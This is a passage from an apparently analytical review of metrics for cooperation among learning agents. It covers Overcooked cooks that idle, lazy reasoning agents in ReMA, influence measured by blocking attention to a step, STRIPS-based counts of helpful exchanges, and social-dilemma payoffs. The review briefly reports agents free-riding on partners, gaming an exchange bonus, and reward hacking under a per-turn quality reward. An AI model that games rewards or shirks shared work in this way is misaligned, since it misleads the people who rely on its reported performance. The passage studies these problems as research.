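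Over five training runs for each of four models, the averages ranged from 60 to 106 apples in Cleanup, from 6.2 to 7.3 deliveries in Asymmetric Advantages and from 85 to 116 apples in Commons Harvest. The Cleanup results varied widely between runs. For three of the four models, the standard deviation was about 40 to 50 apples. To find out which parts of the method mattered, Mao and Perrault removed them one at a time, using Qwen3-4B and a single training run for each version:

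| Version | Cleanup (apples) | Asymmetric Advantages (deliveries) | Commons Harvest (apples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, basic moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained, option menu | 0 | 0.20 | 76.63 |
| Trained, basic moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained, free-form commands instead of a menu | 59.70 | 0 | 91.74 |
| Trained, menu, one shared adapter | 0.10 | 2.25 | 90.44 |
| Trained, menu, private adapters | 93.25 | 6.80 | 95.68 |

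The menu accounted for most of the team's reward in Commons Harvest, where an untrained model with a menu already collected 77 apples. In the other two games, the team needed both the menu and training for a high reward.

A shared adapter did far worse than private ones in Cleanup and Overcooked. Mao and Perrault attribute this to cleaners and eaters pulling the shared weights in opposite directions, which makes all the agents behave alike. In Cleanup, the team with the shared adapter occasionally reached about 55 apples during training and then fell back, which fits this account. The effect is much larger than in the coding and mathematics experiments of Zhao and colleagues, where shared and separate weights usually differed by a few points. One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues' prompts assigned roles, whereas Mao and Perrault's give an agent little more than a number and a description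 of its surroundings. A shared adapter might do much better with role descriptions, but Mao and Perrault didn't test this. They also ran each version only once, so they can't tell how often a shared adapter would fail.

### The cook who waits

In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook in the team with 6.80 deliveries loaded onions in about 69% of its choices and, according to Mao and Perrault, also handled all the later stages. The other waited in about 72% of its choices. Neither passed anything over the counter. Mao and Perrault then tested each cook without its partner. One delivered 4 soups and the other 2, so each could do the whole task. They conclude that the team earned a high reward without coordinating.

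The solo test supports a weaker conclusion. If one cook did everything while the other idled, it should do about as well alone. But the better soloist delivered 41% fewer soups than the team, and the team delivered slightly more than the two soloists combined. Either the waiting cook contributed something, or the cooks did worse alone because they had never trained without a partner. Keeping the partner in the kitchen but making it stand still would help distinguish these explanations. The solo results are also given only as whole numbers, without the number of attempts.

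The cooks could still be sharing the work without using the counter. A menu that Mao and Perrault reproduce shows that both cooks can reach both pots, so one can fill a pot and the other can serve from it without a hand-off. The serving cook would spend many of its choices waiting for soup while its partner loaded onions. *ROTATE* reports this division of labour for the best teams.

The 72% is also a share of choices, not of time. If waiting takes one step and every other option takes six, a cook that waits in 72% of its choices spends only 30% of its time waiting. A record of who loaded each onion and who delivered each soup would show directly how the cooks divided the work.

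An older estimate also suggests that the second cook helped. Carroll, Shah and colleagues, who built this version of Overcooked, estimated in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that one person alone can score about 280 points in 1,200 steps of Asymmetric Advantages. At 20 points a soup, that is between four and five soups in 400 steps, well below the trained team's 6.80.

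*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) had already stated that each player can complete the cooking in this layout without the other. Carroll and colleagues designed the layout to test whether players choose jobs that suit their positions, and they used reward as a proxy for the ability to coordinate. Yet they noticed that in one of the two positions, an agent they had trained left most of the hard work to its partner, a model of human play.

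The evidence is much clearer in Forced Coordination. The trained team delivered 7.57 soups and the untrained model delivered none. Every delivery in this layout requires a hand-off, so training must have taught the cooks to make it. No cook delivered a soup in the solo test, but that adds no evidence because no cook, trained or not, can deliver alone in this layout.

Mao and Perrault's conclusion from these results, that coordination appears only when the layout requires it, is too strong. Their comparison covers two layouts, and the team with 6.80 deliveries comes from one training run with an earlier menu, whose filters they had selected by hand. The conventional networks in *ROTATE* learned to divide the work in Asymmetric Advantages, although the layout did not require it.

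### Cleaners, eaters and surviving patches

In Cleanup, the seven agents took on different roles without being told to. Three ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three ate none and stayed by the river to clean it, and one hardly moved. The version with free-form commands earned 59.70 apples, but all its agents ate apples, and the one that ate the most changed between attempts. A team can therefore earn a fair return in this game without settled roles.

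However, the apple counts don't match the reported reward. Three eaters with at least 57 apples each would have at least 171 in total, but the average team return was 93.25, with a standard deviation of about 17 between attempts. The counts may come from an exceptional attempt or a different version of the team, but Mao and Perrault don't explain the difference. They also checked the agents' roles in only one training run. The split into cleaners and eaters is plausible because the team needs both, but the evidence doesn't show how reliably training produces it.

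Mao and Perrault use Commons Harvest to show that reward can also understate cooperation. In a separate evaluation, the untrained agents had emptied all six patches by about step 200. The trained agents still had about 2.5 patches at step 400, because roughly two of them picked apples while the others waited. Mao and Perrault call the reward "nearly flat", but it rose from 76.73 to 98.29 apples (28%). Using the average from the five training runs, 85.41, the rise would be 11%. Reward and patch survival both improved, but reward changed less than behaviour.

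The length of the episode explains part of the gap. The game ends at step 400, so a patch that survives until then adds nothing to the team's reward. If the game ran for another 400 steps, the trained agents could keep picking while the untrained agents would collect nothing more, and the difference in behaviour would then show up in the reward.

The two games also show how much a behavioural measure depends on interpretation. Mao and Perrault describe waiting as idling in Overcooked and as restraint in Commons Harvest. This may be right, since waiting protects the patches and doesn't help to cook soup, but an agent that has simply learned to wait would look just as restrained. One could test which it is by removing the two agents that pick apples. The remaining agents should start to pick if they were holding back for the team's sake, but not if they only know how to wait.

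### If the task gets done, does idling matter?

A sceptic can reply that the team exists to do the task, and that an idle agent is fine if its help isn't needed. Some designers deliberately reward idleness. The team reward of Jha and colleagues, for example, falls with the number of tokens that the agents use:

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25\,\min\left(1, \frac{\sum_i |\tau_i|}{NL}\right)\right)$$

Here $S$ is 1 if at least one agent finds the right answer and 0 otherwise, $|\tau_i|$ is the number of tokens agent $i$ generates, $N$ is the number of agents and $L$ is each agent's token allowance. In a team of four, a success earns a reward of about 0.94 if one agent uses its full allowance and the others do nothing, and 0.875 if two agents use theirs. The team therefore earns more on average with one worker than with two, unless the second worker raises the chance of success by more than 7% in relative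 terms, for example from 80% to at least 86%.

For a developer who cares only about the result and the cost, this is a good argument, and the case for behavioural measures doesn't refute it. But even this developer needs a solo test to find out whether one agent would be enough, because the team's return doesn't show this. If one agent is enough, there is no reason to pay for the others.

Idling can also lower a team's reward when the partner changes. Biswas and colleagues paired their agents with a scripted cook that always put onions on the counter for its partner to collect. COLE and HSP had each earned 120 with a copy of themselves, but with the scripted cook COLE earned 36 and HSP, the one with few helpful exchanges, earned 0. The pattern isn't general, though. A third kind of agent, MEP, had even fewer helpful exchanges than HSP when playing with a copy, but it earned 43 with the scripted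 cook, the highest of all. Observing a team with its usual partners is more informative than its reward, but it doesn't replace testing the agents with new ones.

People can hide an agent's lack of cooperation by working around it. In the kitchen where passing was optional, the agents ignored between 70% and 98% of the exchanges that human partners started. The team can still earn a respectable reward if the person carries the onions instead.

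### Better rewards and better tasks

Rewards affect whether agents learn to cooperate, so one could also object that a gap between reward and cooperation only shows that the reward was badly chosen. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), the cooks in Forced Coordination got intermediate rewards for useful steps such as placing ingredients. They learned to cooperate when they shared these rewards. When only the cook who took the step was rewarded, with the total unchanged, the number of usable ingredients the supplier provided fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, and the return fell to 0.4.

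Biswas and colleagues went further and rewarded cooperation directly, adding 0.3 times the number of helpful exchanges to the task reward for three kinds of agent. The number of exchanges rose throughout training, while performance on the task stayed about the same. This supports the objection, since changing the reward produced more cooperation. It is also unusually direct evidence for the original argument, because agents that cooperated to clearly different degrees earned about the same task reward.

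Rewarding helpful exchanges still requires a behavioural measure, because someone must first define a helpful exchange and write a program to detect it. Agents can also game this reward, as they can a bonus for delegating. Biswas and colleagues exclude exchanges in which an onion comes back to the cook who gave it away, but a designer can't foresee every such trick. A measure that is part of the training reward also can't serve as an independent check on the trained team.

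A designer could instead choose tasks that are impossible without cooperation, as in Forced Coordination. This works when the designer controls what each agent can reach. It is harder for realistic work because, as *MAC-Bench* (2026) points out, a task can become longer and more difficult without requiring coordination. For example, one agent can write a program with fifty functions by writing them one after another. Developers also want agents to do useful tasks, many of which a single agent could manage.

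Even when a task requires several agents, success doesn't show how much each one did. Shu and colleagues designed their tasks so that no agent has all the skills or resources it needs. The best of the four models they compared, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded in 52% of the tasks, and on average 32% of its agents' actions contributed to success. That average counts every failed task as zero, so it doesn't support Shu and colleagues' conclusion that less than a third of all actions were useful. In the successful tasks, the share must have been about 62%. For the other three models it was between 57% and 65%, so the models differed mainly in how often they succeeded. Even in a typical success, a language model judged that more than a third of the actions contributed nothing.

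*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) takes the opposite approach, with 32 tasks that are trivial for a single agent. If two agents who each see part of the problem do worse than one agent alone, the cause must be difficulty coordinating rather than a lack of ability. This design uses only task scores. Because of the argument about equal returns, we can't conclude how a team works from a single return, but comparing returns under well-chosen conditions, as this design and the solo test do, can reveal a lot.

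### Describing behaviour and measuring it

Looking at behaviour helps only if researchers do it systematically. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a NeurIPS position paper, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers usually don't. They surveyed more than 60 papers on emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that individual members don't show on their own. Only a few papers defined clear measures of it. Most described what happened and reported the most notable episodes. In one, language agents built a society in the game Minecraft, which the researchers ran for a long time before picking out interesting behaviour.

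A striking episode can come from chance, the prompt or what the model could already do alone. La Malfa and colleagues therefore want definitions of emergent behaviour that evidence could contradict. They suggest separating behaviour that serves the agents' stated objective, such as a trick for raising the reward, from behaviour in which the agents start to pursue a different objective. They also present the opposing view, that biologists recognised flocks of birds and ant colonies as emergent by observing them, and that open-ended simulations are for discovery, not benchmarking. That view is reasonable for an exploratory study, but a claim that training has taught agents to cooperate needs a comparison with untrained agents or with agents working alone.

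The complaint applies only partly to Mao and Perrault. They count choices, apples and surviving patches, and they compare trained with untrained agents. But they don't set a threshold in advance for calling an agent an idler or a cleaner.

Measuring behaviour is possible even when success rates are equal, as Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, show for single agents. They took 500 recorded attempts at ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and calculated how likely each of 100 language models would have been to take each recorded action. With $M$ recorded actions, agent $i$ has the coordinates

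$$z_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\left(\ell_{i,1} - \bar{\ell}_i,\ \dots,\ \ell_{i,M} - \bar{\ell}_i\right)$$

where $\ell_{i,m}$ is the logarithm of the probability that agent $i$ gives to action $m$, and $\bar{\ell}_i$ is its average over all the actions. Two agents are close on the map if they favour the same actions in the same situations. Placing a new agent on the map doesn't require running it in the game.

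Fujikawa and colleagues then ran the models on new tasks to see whether neighbours on the map acted alike. On one task, a model, its five nearest neighbours and the five models closest to it in size all succeeded. Four of the five neighbours took the same short route as the model, while three of the five models of similar size took longer ones.

Across all 100 models, a model's action sequences were more similar to those of its five nearest neighbours on the map than to those of the rest, by 0.88 standard deviations. For the five models with the closest success rates, the difference was 0.65. Models with similar success rates therefore tend to act alike, but neighbours on the map do so more strongly. The difference for neighbours on the map was still 0.61 after controlling for success rate and model size.

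The advantage over success rates was clear only in ALFWorld, the source of the recorded attempts. In three other environments, the two ways of choosing similar models mostly worked about equally well. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results don't separate lasting differences between models from variation between attempts. The method also can't place a model whose provider doesn't release the probabilities the model assigns to given text.

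A map of this kind could show that one cook tends to wait where another would fetch a dish, but not whether the waiting delays its partner, because that depends on what the partner does next.

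## Measuring whether agents contribute and depend on each other

To find out whether a waiting cook delays its partner, researchers have to measure how agents affect one another. An agent's contribution is how much it changes the team's result, and its influence is how much its actions change what its partners do next. Interdependence is how much one agent's actions rely on what another has done.

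An agent can score high on one of these measures and low on another. A cook that blocks a doorway forces its partner to walk around, so it has a lot of influence but a negative contribution. A cook that works alone in its own half of the kitchen contributes every soup it delivers, even though the cooks exchange nothing. Two cooks that pass the same onion back and forth rely on each other, but the team gains nothing.

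Language agents can strongly influence one another in a discussion while contributing little to the group's accuracy. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), Batra, Thukral and colleagues had three copies of a model answer questions, read one another's answers and revise their own. After twelve rounds, 94 to 99% of the groups that had begun in disagreement were unanimous, compared with about 36% when the agents revised without seeing the others' answers. Yet three rounds of discussion raised accuracy by only about one percentage point over a vote on the initial answers, and unanimous wrong answers became 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than without communication. According to *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026), influence helps only if the agents most competent on the question at hand have it.

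### Lazy agents

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) coined the term "lazy agent" in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They trained small networks to control pairs of players in mazes, with one reward for the team. When a single central learner controlled both players, it settled on policies in which one player worked and the other was idle.

Their explanation is that once one player has a useful policy, the other player's experiments interfere with it and lower the team's reward. Their example, which they credit to Hausknecht, is a two-player football team. Suppose the better player scores with 30% of its shots and the weaker one with 10%. The team scores fewer goals when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice it needs to improve.

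Zhang calls free-riding under a shared reward the direct counterpart of this problem in language-model teams, but the causes differ. The footballer stops trying because its attempts hurt the team, whereas a free-riding agent gets a positive advantage for its partner's work.

Sunehag and colleagues estimate the team's future reward as the sum of one estimate per agent, which the networks learn from the team reward alone. They also recommend that agents share weights, because agents with the same policy can't settle into a pattern where one works and another idles. But this protection weakens when agents receive role labels, since the policy can then depend on the role.

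ReMA, a system for mathematical reasoning, has two agents that share weights but have different roles. A meta-thinking agent plans and checks the work, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. They take turns, and training gives every turn the same advantage, based on the final answer. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the reasoning agent often left its work to the meta-thinking agent. In one recorded case, the agents were asked how many ways the letters of "ELLIPSE" can be arranged. The meta-thinking agent overlooked the second E and calculated 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent gave a blank reply and then, when told to finish, gave 2,520 as the answer.

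### Hiding a step from the model

To measure such laziness, Zhang and colleagues adapted a method that Bogdan, Macar and colleagues introduced in *Thought Anchors* (2025) for sentences in a single model's reasoning. It relies on attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. It works as follows:

1. The agents complete a rollout.
2. The procedure blocks all attention to the tokens of one step, in every layer of the model.
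3. The model computes the probabilities of the tokens in the following step again.
4. The procedure compares these probabilities with the normal ones.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

$$D = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the normal probability of token $v$ and $q(v)$ is its probability with the step hidden. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 normally and 0.5 each with the step hidden, the divergence is 0.37. Hiding a blank reply changes almost nothing, so the divergence is close to zero. It is also close to zero for a reply that repeats what the partner has just written, because the model can still read the original.

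Both ReMA agents had substantial influence before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent had much less than its partner. A prompt that forbade trivial replies narrowed the gap but did not close it. Accuracy on MATH500 was 75.0% before training, 74.4% after it and 75.6% with the new prompt. These differences amount to three to six problems out of 500, so the main result is the shift in influence. When Zhang and colleagues tracked a 7B model through training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero. ReMA's reward on a 7B model also collapsed to zero after about 150 steps, so part of the late decline in influence may have occurred because training broke down more generally.

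Bogdan and colleagues note that the method assumes token probabilities capture what a sentence means and blocking attention doesn't make the model behave abnormally. They checked the results against resampling, in which the model writes a different sentence and continues from there, repeated 100 times. Across 20 reasoning records from one 14B model, the correlation between the two measures averaged 0.20, and 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. They consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and also captures indirect effects. But the correlation is too weak for judging single steps, so averages over many steps are safer.

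The resampling results also suggest that an agent's role affects its score. Sentences that planned or backtracked changed the final answer more than sentences that calculated, since a calculation often follows from the plan. An agent that plans may therefore have more influence than one that calculates, even if the calculations are necessary and correct. This makes it unfair to compare ReMA's two agents with each other. It is fairer to compare the reasoning agent before and after training, and its influence fell in that comparison too.

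The effect of blocking attention also depends on the model's design. Batra and colleagues compared blocking attention to partners' messages with replacing those messages with neutral filler. In Qwen3.5-9B, 24 of the 32 layers carry information forward in a running memory that attention blocking cannot reach, and blocking changed the model's answers only 80% as much as replacement did. In two models that use attention in every layer, blocking changed the answers 117% and 132% as much as replacement. This larger effect may be a sign of the abnormal behaviour that Bogdan and colleagues' second assumption rules out. ReMA's Qwen2.5 models also use attention in every layer, so such behaviour is the main concern for them.

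### Why training might cause laziness

Zhang and colleagues blame a detail of ReMA's training objective. To stop long conversations from dominating the update, it divides each rollout's update by the number of turns, $T$. Turn $t$ then contributes $g_t = Z_t/T$, where $Z_t$ is the undivided update for that turn. For a short and a long rollout with the same beginning and the same final reward,

$$\frac{\lVert g_t^{\text{short}}\rVert}{\lVert g_t^{\text{long}}\rVert} = \frac{T_{\text{long}}}{T_{\text{short}}}\cdot\frac{\lVert Z_t^{\text{short}}\rVert}{\lVert Z_t^{\text{long}}\rVert}$$

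Dividing a rollout's update by its number of turns gives each turn more weight in a shorter rollout. If all turns would otherwise contribute equally, a turn in a two-turn rollout counts three times as much as a turn in a six-turn rollout. Over the first 20 training steps, rollouts with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than the others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the division favours laziness.

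This works for right answers but not for wrong ones. They write that a short failure receives a smaller penalty than a long one, but their formula makes the short failure's penalty three times as large. If lazy and active rollouts succeed equally often, and their lengths don't depend on success, the extra encouragement for short successes and the extra discouragement for short failures cancel on average. The division then only magnifies a preference that already exists. It speeds up the drift towards laziness if lazy rollouts succeed more often, which could happen if the reasoning agent mostly adds mistakes to its partner's work.

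### Rewarding influence

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two rewards, each with a weight of 0.1, to the usual advantage.

One method rewards an agent for influencing the next step. It deletes a step from the history and measures how the log-probability of the recorded next step changes. It then averages this change over steps from other rollouts with nearly the same meaning, so that the score doesn't depend on one choice of words. The method is called "Shapley-inspired", but it averages over similar steps, not over subteams. As printed, the formula subtracts the log-probability with the step from the log-probability without it, so a step that raises the probability of the next one from 0.1 to 0.4 scores −1.39. This would penalise an agent whenever its partner builds on its work, so it is probably a misprint. Even with the sign reversed, an agent could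 earn the reward by giving bad instructions that its partner follows.

The other new reward is for restarting, which the reasoning agent does by writing a marker that discards its earlier replies. If the final answer is right, the agent earns +1 when hiding those replies makes that answer more likely and −1 when hiding them makes it less likely. If the answer is wrong, the rewards are reversed. The base model rarely restarts by itself, so Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart.

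These are the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5:

| System | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent trained with GRPO | 45.7% | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Untrained pair | 30.6% | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| ReMA | 42.6% | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Dr. MAMR | 48.1% | 58.4% | 62.5% |

ReMA's training improved the average at every size despite the laziness, but the pair still did worse than a single trained agent. Dr. MAMR beat both. The influence of both agents rose during Dr. MAMR's training, but this is weak evidence that it fixed the laziness, because it directly rewards influence.

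Zhang and colleagues also trained 7B versions with one part of the remedy missing. On the four benchmarks they report for these versions, the averages are:

| System (7B) | Average |
|---|---|
| Dr. MAMR | 50.0% |
| Without restarts | 47.2% |
| With the division by turns | 45.0% |
| Without the influence reward | 43.6% |
| Single agent trained with GRPO | 46.2% |
| ReMA | 41.0% |

Every part improved accuracy, and the influence reward improved it most. But the comparison doesn't include the agents' influence, so it can't show which part reduced laziness. The single agent wasn't trained to restart, and without restarts the pair's lead over it shrinks from 3.8 points to 0.9. Two of the four benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems.

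Zhang and colleagues tried rewarding the quality of each turn, as scored by a separate model, but training collapsed within about 30 steps. They attribute this to reward hacking. However, their formula adds the score to the ratio of new to old probabilities instead of to the advantage, which could destabilise training by itself.

### Counting exchanges that serve the goal

The interdependence metric of Biswas and colleagues needs only a record of actions and game states, so it works for any kind of agent. They translate the game into STRIPS, a planning notation from 1971 that describes an action by the facts that must be true beforehand and those the action makes true or false. For example, to put an onion on a counter, a cook must be holding the onion and the counter must be empty. Afterwards, the onion is on the counter and the counter is no longer empty.

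A program then searches for pairs of actions by different agents in which the earlier action made true something that the later one required:

$$\text{add}(a_j^{\,t}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{\,t+k}), \qquad i \neq j$$

Agent $j$ gives an object and agent $i$ receives it. The pair is called constructive, meaning that the exchange is helpful, if it meets two conditions. The object must end up as part of the goal, like an onion in a delivered soup. It also must not travel in a loop, which means that the giver never gets it back in the same state and the receiver had not held it in that state before.

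An agent can also provide information that another agent needs. In a search-and-rescue example, a firefighter who finds a victim makes the location known, and a nurse needs that location to reach the victim. Messages between language agents could count in the same way, but someone would first have to list the facts that a message can supply.

Biswas and colleagues tested a fourth agent, FCP, alongside COLE, MEP and HSP. All four learned by playing with a varied population of partners, and they differ mainly in how their designers created that variety. Each agent played with a scripted cook, a copy of itself, a learned model of human play, and people. The user study had 36 participants, including five in a pilot, and each participant played 16 one-minute rounds. With the scripted cook, COLE averaged 0.6 constructive exchanges, compared with 4.4 if both cooks had followed the cooperative plan.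 HSP and FCP had none. In the kitchen where passing was optional, HSP earned the highest reward with the model of human play. It earned 160 with 4.5 constructive exchanges, while COLE earned 100 with 7.5.

These are the averages with human partners. The figures per soup follow from a reward of 20 points a soup.

| Agent | Reward, passing optional | Exchanges | Per soup | Reward, Forced Coordination | Exchanges | Per soup |
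|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 0.5 | 56.9 | 11.37 | 4.0 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 44.1 | 8.69 | 3.9 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 0.7 | 60.6 | 12.05 | 4.0 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 35.3 | 7.06 | 4.0 |

The last column shows why reward tracks interdependence so closely in Forced Coordination. Every soup needs three onions and a dish, and all four have to cross the counter, so the metric is four times the number of soups and adds almost no information beyond the reward. It is more informative where passing is optional, but the raw count there partly reflects how many soups a team makes. FCP had about half as many exchanges as COLE but more per soup, so exchanges per soup is a better measure than the total.

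The players' impressions were more favourable than the counts. In the optional layout, they were asked whether their partner had responded to their attempts to work together. Their average rating was 3.33 out of 5, significantly above the neutral 3, although the agents had ignored most of the exchanges that people started. Biswas and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on questionnaires. But players may have noticed help that the metric doesn't count, such as a partner keeping out of their way.

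Biswas and colleagues point out that the rule against loops can exclude useful handovers. If a nurse hands over a medical kit to free her hands, then takes it back and treats the victim with it, the loan was useful but doesn't count, because the kit returned to her unchanged. They suggest labelling the kit "passed temporarily" during the loan. That would make the loan count, but someone would have to decide that it was useful, which is what the metric is supposed to establish.

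### Learning about a partner when it pays

Mao and Perrault concluded from their two kitchens that coordination appears only when the layout requires it. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, provide a better test of what makes agents attend to their partners. They trained agents with recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, to play Overcooked with partners whose policies were fixed. Some partners were fast at preparing ingredients and others at serving soup. The agent could switch its partner between these jobs at any time. The agent wasn't rewarded for recognising partners, but a team delivers fewer soups if a fast server is assigned to prepare ingredients.

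To find out what the agent remembered, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the partner's speed from the network's memory. At the start of a round, the probes did no better than ones trained on random numbers, but they improved as the round went on. They were most accurate for agents that had trained with varied partners and could choose their partner's job, less accurate for agents that had trained with a single partner, and least accurate for agents that had trained with equally varied partners but could not choose their partner's job. Being able to use knowledge about partners evidently mattered more than having trained with many of them.

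A probe can show that information is present, but not that the agent uses it. Batra and colleagues could read from Qwen3.5-9B's internal state whether a message was attributed to a professor or a member of the public, yet the attribution barely changed the model's answers. Mon-Williams and colleagues have more direct evidence of use. Halfway through a round, they replaced the agent's partner with one that had the opposite strengths. The agent moved the new partner to the other job, and soup production recovered in all three layouts tested. Training had included such replacements in half of the rounds.

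Another of their experiments complicates the "only" in the title. "Blind" agents received information about their own square but not about their partner, and couldn't choose their partner's job. Blind agents trained with partners of varying reliability delivered 9.43 soups per round, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without a memory. Agents therefore don't need control over a partner to learn to work with different ones. But the soup counts don't prove that the blind agents recognised their partners, since they may have learned a single cautious policy that suits most partners.

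These results are further evidence against Mao and Perrault's claim. In the Cramped Room layout, a cook can make a soup alone, but the agents still learned to use their partners well. A better version of the claim is that agents learn to coordinate when it raises their reward and training lets them discover this. The evidence comes from small networks with fixed partners and a built-in way to direct them, so it may not apply to language agents that learn at the same time.

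### Hard cases

Suppose a reviewer reads every program that a coder writes and finds an error in three out of 100. Hiding its usual reply that the program is fine hardly changes the coder's next step, so attention suppression makes the reviewer look lazy. A reward for influence could teach the reviewer to raise false alarms. The interdependence metric, by contrast, can overrate a reviewer. If a program needs approval before release, the metric counts every approval as constructive, even from a reviewer that reads nothing.

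Removing the reviewer would show its contribution, but only over many runs, since there is a 22% chance that 50 programs contain no error for it to find. Reruns also add noise. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that each change rewrites the text that later agents receive and can trigger different responses. It is quicker to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches.

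An agent held in reserve is even harder to judge from a record. Suppose one searcher succeeds 90% of the time, and a second stays silent unless the first fails, then succeeds in 80% of those cases. In nine runs out of ten, the reserve has no influence and takes part in no exchange, and removing it changes nothing. Yet it raises the team's success rate from 90% to 98%. If the main searcher always fails, the reserve adds 80 percentage points instead of eight. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that once agents interact, an agent's contribution must depend on which others are present. A tester can tell a useful reserve from a lazy agent by deliberately making the main searcher fail.

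Two cooks who needlessly exchange many onions would score high on influence, because each one's next move depends on what the other has just put down. The interdependence metric leaves out onions that go back and forth or never reach a soup. But if a cook passes an onion to a partner standing next to the onion supply, and the onion ends up in a soup, the metric overrates the pair by counting the exchange as constructive, even though it saved no time. To test whether passing helped, the same cooks can play again with the counter blocked. If they deliver as many soups, the exchanges contributed nothing.

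## Judging agents whose interests partly conflict

Agents that act for different people or companies usually have separate rewards, and what raises one agent's reward may lower another's. They often face a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In this version, the first number in each cell is agent 1's reward and the second is agent 2's:

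| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Agent 1 therefore gets more by defecting whatever agent 2 does, and the same is true of agent 2. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

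Cooperation is even harder to judge from an agent's own reward than from a team's return, because an agent can raise its reward by making the others worse off. A rise in a team's return at least means the team is doing its task better. If agent 1 averages 3 per round, both agents may have cooperated throughout. But agent 1 would also average 3 by always defecting against a partner that cooperates half the time, getting 5 in half the rounds and 1 in the rest, while the partner would average 0.5.

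The agents' total reward shows whether both cooperated, because only mutual cooperation gives a total of 6 per round. But it doesn't show what either agent would do if its partner defected. With a cooperative partner, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 per round, and so does one that plays tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the partner's last move). A defector could exploit the agent that always cooperates in every round, but could exploit the tit-for-tat agent only once.

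### Classing policies by what they do

In a game with hundreds of steps, a single move rarely counts as cooperating or defecting. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore apply these labels to whole policies. They choose a measure of behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and set two thresholds. A policy below the lower threshold counts as cooperative and one above the upper threshold as defecting, while a policy in between is neither. Pairing policies from the two classes and averaging their returns gives a payoff table like the one above. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the table satisfies

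$$R > P,\qquad R > S,\qquad 2R > T + S,\qquad \text{and}\quad T > R \ \text{ or } \ P > S$$

Two cooperators each get a return of $R$, and two defectors each get $P$. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets $S$ and the defector gets $T$. If $T > R$, an agent can defect out of greed, and if $P > S$, it can defect out of fear that its partner will defect. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives.

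Leibo and colleagues trained small networks on two such games. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a player for a while, but firing itself earns no reward. They measured defection by how often a player fired while both were in the game. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and every wolf near the capture gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. They measured cooperation by the average number of wolves at a capture.

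To compute the payoff tables, Leibo and colleagues grouped policies by training condition rather than sorting them one by one. In Gathering, they first found that players fired more when apples were scarce or removals lasted longer. They then treated policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. The labels therefore depend on how agents typically behaved under each condition. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, while Wolfpack also produced games in which only greed or only fear motivated defection.

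Leibo and colleagues found that larger networks defected more than smaller ones in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. They explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. This makes the labels harder to interpret, because a Gathering player that rarely fires may just have poor aim.

Leibo and colleagues recommend "tracking social behavior metrics in addition to reward" as a widely applicable method, and use it to study which conditions lead to cooperation. Later that year, several of them made the stronger claim that researchers should judge agents by their behaviour and not by reward alone. Mao and Perrault cite the earlier work for this claim, although that work doesn't argue for it.

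### Four measures of a group

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues argue that tracking individual rewards is not enough to describe a system of several learning agents. In their game, agents collect apples, and each trains only on its own harvest. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and not at all once an area is bare. Agents can fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps.

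Perolat and colleagues describe the group with four measures. For $N$ agents and an episode of $T$ steps, where $R^i$ is the return of agent $i$, they are

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_i R^i}{T}\right], \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}$$

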